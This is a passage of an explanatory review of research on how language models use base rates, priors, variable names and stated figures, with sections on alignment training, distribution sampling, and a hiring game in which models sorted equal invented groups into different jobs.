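GPT-4 got the average right in every version, but the hours it picked shifted towards those with better grades. Its picks fell by 8.5 hours, more than half a standard deviation, when fewer hours were graded better, and rose by 1.8 hours when more hours were. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. Telling the model to avoid the bias did not remove it.

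The main weakness is that the request was ambiguous. Someone who sees a list of graded hours and has to pick a number might reasonably think the questioner wants a good one. Sivaprasad and colleagues got similar results with other wordings, but a clearer test would ask for the hours of the next person drawn at random from the same group. Their theory also doesn't explain why the downward shift was almost five times as large as the upward one.

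The control result is also weaker than it looks. The researchers found no significant difference between GPT-4's picks and the original list, but their test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. A model that picked 45 every time would pass, although the hours of 100 real people would range from roughly 10 to 80.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 about 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. For each, they requested the average, the ideal, and simply "the number". In 304 of the 444 cases with usable answers, or 68%, the plain answer was on the ideal side of the model's own average. Without any pull toward the ideal, the share should have been about half. It was between 54% and 78% for the other models. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the share by 3 to 11 percentage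 points in Llama models, but most of the untuned models also showed the pull.

These answers are inconsistent with each other, but nobody compared them with actual behaviour. If GPT-4's average for television was too high, the plain answer might have been closer to the truth. This problem doesn't arise with glubbing because the researchers knew the real average.

In a medical test, GPT-4 played a doctor and decided how many weeks patients would need before discharge. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its answer differed from its own average in the direction of its ideal, which was usually a shorter time. A hospital that planned its beds with these figures would expect patients to leave earlier than they do. But a doctor who sets a discharge date may be stating a goal, so this task was also unclear about whether the model should forecast or recommend.

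People show a similar pull towards ideals when they name a typical amount. However, the size and direction of the pull in people and in models were almost uncorrelated (−0.02) across the quantities tested. A builder therefore cannot correct a model's answers by assuming that ideals pull them the same way they pull people's.

### Alignment training and predictions of behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict human-written text. They then train this base model to give answers that human raters prefer, as part of alignment. Raters may prefer an answer because it is kind or sensible, even if few people would act that way, so this training could make the model worse at predicting behaviour.

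Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with aligned versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, for example, a model read the record of a negotiation up to an offer, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to acceptance. They then checked whether the base or the aligned model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices.

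| Game | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to trust a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |

Base models beat aligned models in 213 of 235 comparisons. These exclude pairs in which neither model predicted well or either one gave too little probability to the available choices. Telling the models to predict what a human would do did not help the aligned ones, which won only 3 of the 108 comparisons that used this prompt.

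The result reversed in simpler settings. Aligned models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models in single-round games, and about twice as often in choices between two lotteries. They also predicted better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues explain that people's choices in simple games are fairly close to what theory recommends, whereas in longer games people reward, punish and adapt to one another.

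These counts show how often base models did better, but not by how much. The comparisons are not independent, since 97 of the 235 came from one model family, Qwen. The explanation also combines two kinds of norm, what game theory recommends and what raters approve of. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory recommends betraying the other player, which raters would be unlikely to praise as kind. Training on raters' preferences therefore does not obviously explain why the aligned models' predictions for single-round games were closer to game theory. Those models may instead have learned textbook problems better.

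Anyone who wants to predict behaviour has reason to test a base model alongside the aligned one, especially if people's decisions depend on a long history with each other.

### Describing a population and imitating its members

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, asking for one answer at a time and tallying the answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether this works even when the model can state the correct shares. They asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

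The same thing happened without any stated target. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. For example, always answering A when the target is 70% A gives an error of 0.30. Over five targets, GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call. The best of seven alternative prompts, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, reduced the error only to 0.43. When GPT-4o described the distribution instead, its error was 0.03.

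Instruction tuning made the problem worse. In three families of smaller models, the average error was about 0.2 before tuning and between 0.34 and 0.54 afterwards. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32, then 0.41, then 0.44. The researchers also took a base model and added the changes from tuning in steps. The error was higher with the full change than with none, and higher still at 125%. This is good evidence that tuning caused the loss of variety.

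GPT-4o answered 100 questions from real opinion surveys as 100 invented respondents with realistic combinations of age, sex, race, education, income and party. The error was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the population's answers, with no invented respondents. In a separate check, 57% of respondent-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repetitions.

A model that always gives a respondent's most likely answer makes the same mistake as the teacher who gave ten pupils a B because each had a 60% chance of one. Users should therefore ask directly for the share of people giving each answer when they want a forecast for a group, and for a probability when they want one for a person. If an application needs separate respondents, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording and the order of the options between calls, which reduced the error by 21%, to about 0.36.

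Asking a model to describe a group's answers works better than asking it to imitate the group's members, but an error of 0.22 still puts more than a fifth of the answers in the wrong category. The model's description is a stated statistic, and a real survey should replace it where one exists.

### When variable names and examples disagree

A prompt can also bring in knowledge about a population without stating any figures. If a column of numbers is headed "age", a model may use what it learned about age in training as a prior for interpreting them. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much such names influenced models when the examples in the prompt contradicted them. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3.5-397B.

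The tasks used textbook formulas in which two inputs play different roles. For instance, a beam's depth affects how far it bends much more than its width does. Under the same load, a beam 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep bends a quarter as much as one 200 wide and 100 deep. A model scored +1 if its predictions had the formula's ratio, −1 if they had the inverse ratio, and 0 if swapping the two numbers made no difference.

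Each prompt first contained five examples in which the two inputs were equal, so the examples could not show which input mattered more. With the real names, the typical score was 0.89. The researchers then replaced the examples one by one with ones in which the inputs' roles were swapped, so that the column called "width" behaved like depth. When all five examples contradicted the names, the score was −0.24. With neutral labels instead of the names, it was −0.86.

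The researchers define the prior weight as the share of the prediction that comes from the names:

prior weight = (score with names − score with neutral labels) / (1 − score with neutral labels)

With five contradicting examples, this gives (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. The weight varied by task, from 0.17 for a formula about bending forces to 1.00 for one about soil strength, where the examples had no effect. It also varied by model, from an average of 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash.

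The scores can also be converted to probabilities, as Ma and colleagues do in their Bayesian model. A score of −0.86 corresponds to a 7% chance that the names are right, and −0.24 to a 38% chance. The corresponding odds are about 0.075 and 0.61, so the names multiplied the odds by about eight. Each contradicting example multiplied them by about 0.6, so it took roughly four examples to cancel the names' effect.

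The Bayesian model fitted four of the five language models well, and the weight given to the names fell towards zero as the number of contradicting examples rose to 20. But a language model can fit a Bayesian pattern and still give the evidence too little weight. The examples came from exact formulas with no random error, so five examples that all fit the swapped roles are close to proof that someone mislabelled the columns. The prior should then hardly matter, as with the roll of an 8 from the bag of dice. The language models had to answer without extended reasoning, which may have made the pattern harder to detect.

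The 0.33 figure does not transfer to predictions about people. A name such as "depth" refers to a physical law that holds everywhere, while "sex" or "postcode" refers to tendencies that differ between places and change over time. People's outcomes are also much noisier than a beam's. Five older drivers with no claims would be weak evidence against a well-established link between age and accidents, so a model should give the name more weight there than it deserves in the beam task. If the link came from a stereotype, the name might deserve no weight at all.

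A builder can measure the effect of column names by running the same records with real names and with neutral labels, then comparing the predictions for people whose outcomes are known. Ma and colleagues made this comparison on 20 real datasets, mostly from science and engineering. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Real names raised the typical R² by 0.34 when the prompt had five examples, but by only 0.04 when it had 100. When they attached the names to the wrong columns, the gain at five examples fell to 0.05.

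Models can also give a single example too much weight. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked four small models to work out a hidden arithmetic operation or the meaning of invented words from a few examples. Making one example wrong reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct. The size of the loss also depended on the wrong example's position, although the order carried no information. A user can easily check for this order effect by shuffling the examples and asking again.

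### A hiring game with equal groups

A model can also come to treat groups differently when every example is genuine. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a hiring game that psychologists had devised for people. The player advises the mayor of an invented city and fills 40 vacancies, one at a time, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. After each choice, the player learns whether the hire succeeded. The aim is to make as many successful hires as possible.

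Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player does not know this. The researchers measured how far the player sorted the groups into different kinds of job, using an index from 0 to 2. The index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly over the four kinds of job, 1 if each group is split equally between two kinds, and 2 if each group works in only one.

| Player | Stratification index |
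|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Leading language models, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The models sorted the groups more strictly than people did. The jobs each group ended up in generally changed from one run to the next, so the invented names probably did not cause the sorting. Newer and larger models sorted more strictly than older ones from the same family, even though they did better on a common test of social bias. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

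Correct arithmetic can lead to the same result. Suppose the player starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each group. After one Tufa doctor succeeds, Bayes' rule gives the next Tufa doctor a two-thirds chance of success, while an untried Reku doctor still has a chance of one half. Hiring another Tufa doctor is then the best choice for this vacancy. After nine successes and one failure, the Tufa estimate is 83%, but the player still knows nothing about Reku doctors because, as in the selective labels problem, it sees results only for the group it chose.

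The score gives the player no reason to change strategy either. All the applicants are equally good, so any way of filling the jobs produces 36 successes on average. The harm falls on the groups that never get a chance at the better jobs.

Telling the player that every group succeeds 90% of the time would correct the player's estimates. Giving only the overall rate for all applicants would help less. If the player treats that rate as equivalent to ten earlier hires with nine successes, one Tufa success raises the estimate for Tufa doctors from 90% to 91%. A player who always chooses the highest estimate will still choose Tufa, so a tiny gap in predictions can completely separate the groups by job.

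Wu and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to the sorting. Making their answers more random reduced it significantly in only one of four models. Removing the points did not eliminate the sorting, since the average index was 1.13 when models placed refugees in cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. Giving the models more information about each person reduced the sorting, but not reliably.

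The most effective remedy was to make diversity part of the stated goal. This leads the model to hire from groups it would otherwise not have hired from, which produces evidence about them, although the goal itself gives no information about their abilities. A real employer would first have to check whether the law allows a hiring target based on group membership. Choosing at random among applicants with nearly equal estimates would have a similar effect without such a target.

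### A frequency, a recommendation and an instruction

In each of these experiments, the right response depends on the purpose of the information in the prompt. Suppose a company asks a model to forecast how many days of leave an employee will take next year. Her records show that she averaged 14 days a year over four years, and the prompt contains the sentence "Staff take 25 days."

If the 25-day figure comes from payroll records, it is a frequency, and the model should combine it with her own record. If employees differ enough that the company average counts as only two years of data, her four years get a credibility weight of 4/6, and the forecast is about 18 days.

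If the sentence comes from a handbook urging staff to use their full allowance, it is a recommendation, like the leaflet about the tablets, so the forecast should stay near 14. Raising it towards 25 because 25 is better for her would repeat the mistake in the glubbing experiment.

The sentence may instead be an instruction to budget 25 days of leave for everyone, perhaps because the company must set aside money for leave staff are entitled to take. The model should then enter 25. If someone later asks how much leave the employee will probably take, the instruction should not affect the answer.

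If it is unclear which meaning the user intended, the model can respond with a clarifying question. If it has to answer at once, it can forecast 14 and add that the forecast would be about 18 if staff actually take an average of 25.

### Figures without a source

A user may state a frequency without giving its source. For example, a manager asks how likely a new worker is to leave within a year, and writes that 40% of people from the worker's recruitment agency do. In the company's own records, 6 of the 30 earlier workers from this agency (20%) left within a year.

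The model has to decide how many records the 40% is worth. If the figure counts as m workers, the combined estimate is:

estimate = (6 + 0.4 × m) / (30 + m)

| Weight of the manager's figure | Estimated chance of leaving |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 20% |
| 10 workers | 25% |
| 30 workers | 30% |
| 300 workers | 38% |

A figure from a large survey of similar workers could justify the weight in the last row. A figure with no source warrants much less weight, because it may be a guess, an old number, or a rate for a different kind of job. It may also come from the same 30 workers, in which case using it would count some of them twice. An estimate of 25% would be reasonable here if the model's output includes an explanation that its own data suggest 20% and that the manager's figure raised the estimate from there.

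Ignoring every unsourced figure would also be a mistake, because the manager may know something that isn't in the records, such as a recent change at the agency. If the company had no records, even a rough figure could be better than none. The model should ask for the source when the answer would affect the decision, for instance if the manager plans to reject anyone with a risk above 30%. If a user writes "suppose that 40% leave", the case is hypothetical and the model can use the figure as given.

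A model also needs to detect when a stated figure conflicts with its training data. If a prompt states that 90% of American doctors are women, the model should point out that the share is closer to a third before using either number. It can do this without criticising the user for mentioning a group statistic, the way GPT-4o and Claude criticised Person X.

### Training models to weigh evidence

Prompt instructions do not reliably produce this behaviour. They did not remove the pull in the glubbing experiment or make GPT-4o sample correctly. When Shao and colleagues told models to count each source once, the models sometimes followed the instruction perfectly but became less accurate.

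Training has a stronger effect, though in the stages of OLMo 2 that effect was harmful. Some researchers now train models directly on exact Bayesian answers. Shao and colleagues cite one such project, which covers secondhand reports of known origin. This approach is promising for artificial problems, because a researcher who sets the base rate and the reliability of the evidence can calculate every correct answer.

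The choice of training problems matters as much as the training method. A model trained only on accurate base rates could learn to rely on any percentage in a prompt, and one trained only on misleading base rates could learn to ignore them all. The training set would need to present the same figure as a measured rate, a recommendation, an instruction and a guess, with varying amounts of evidence about the individual. Doing well on these problems still would not show that the model can assess the quality of a real statistic, because real prompts rarely include information about how reliable their figures are. Researchers would have to test that ability on people whose outcomes they know, using some stated figures that are accurate and some that are not.
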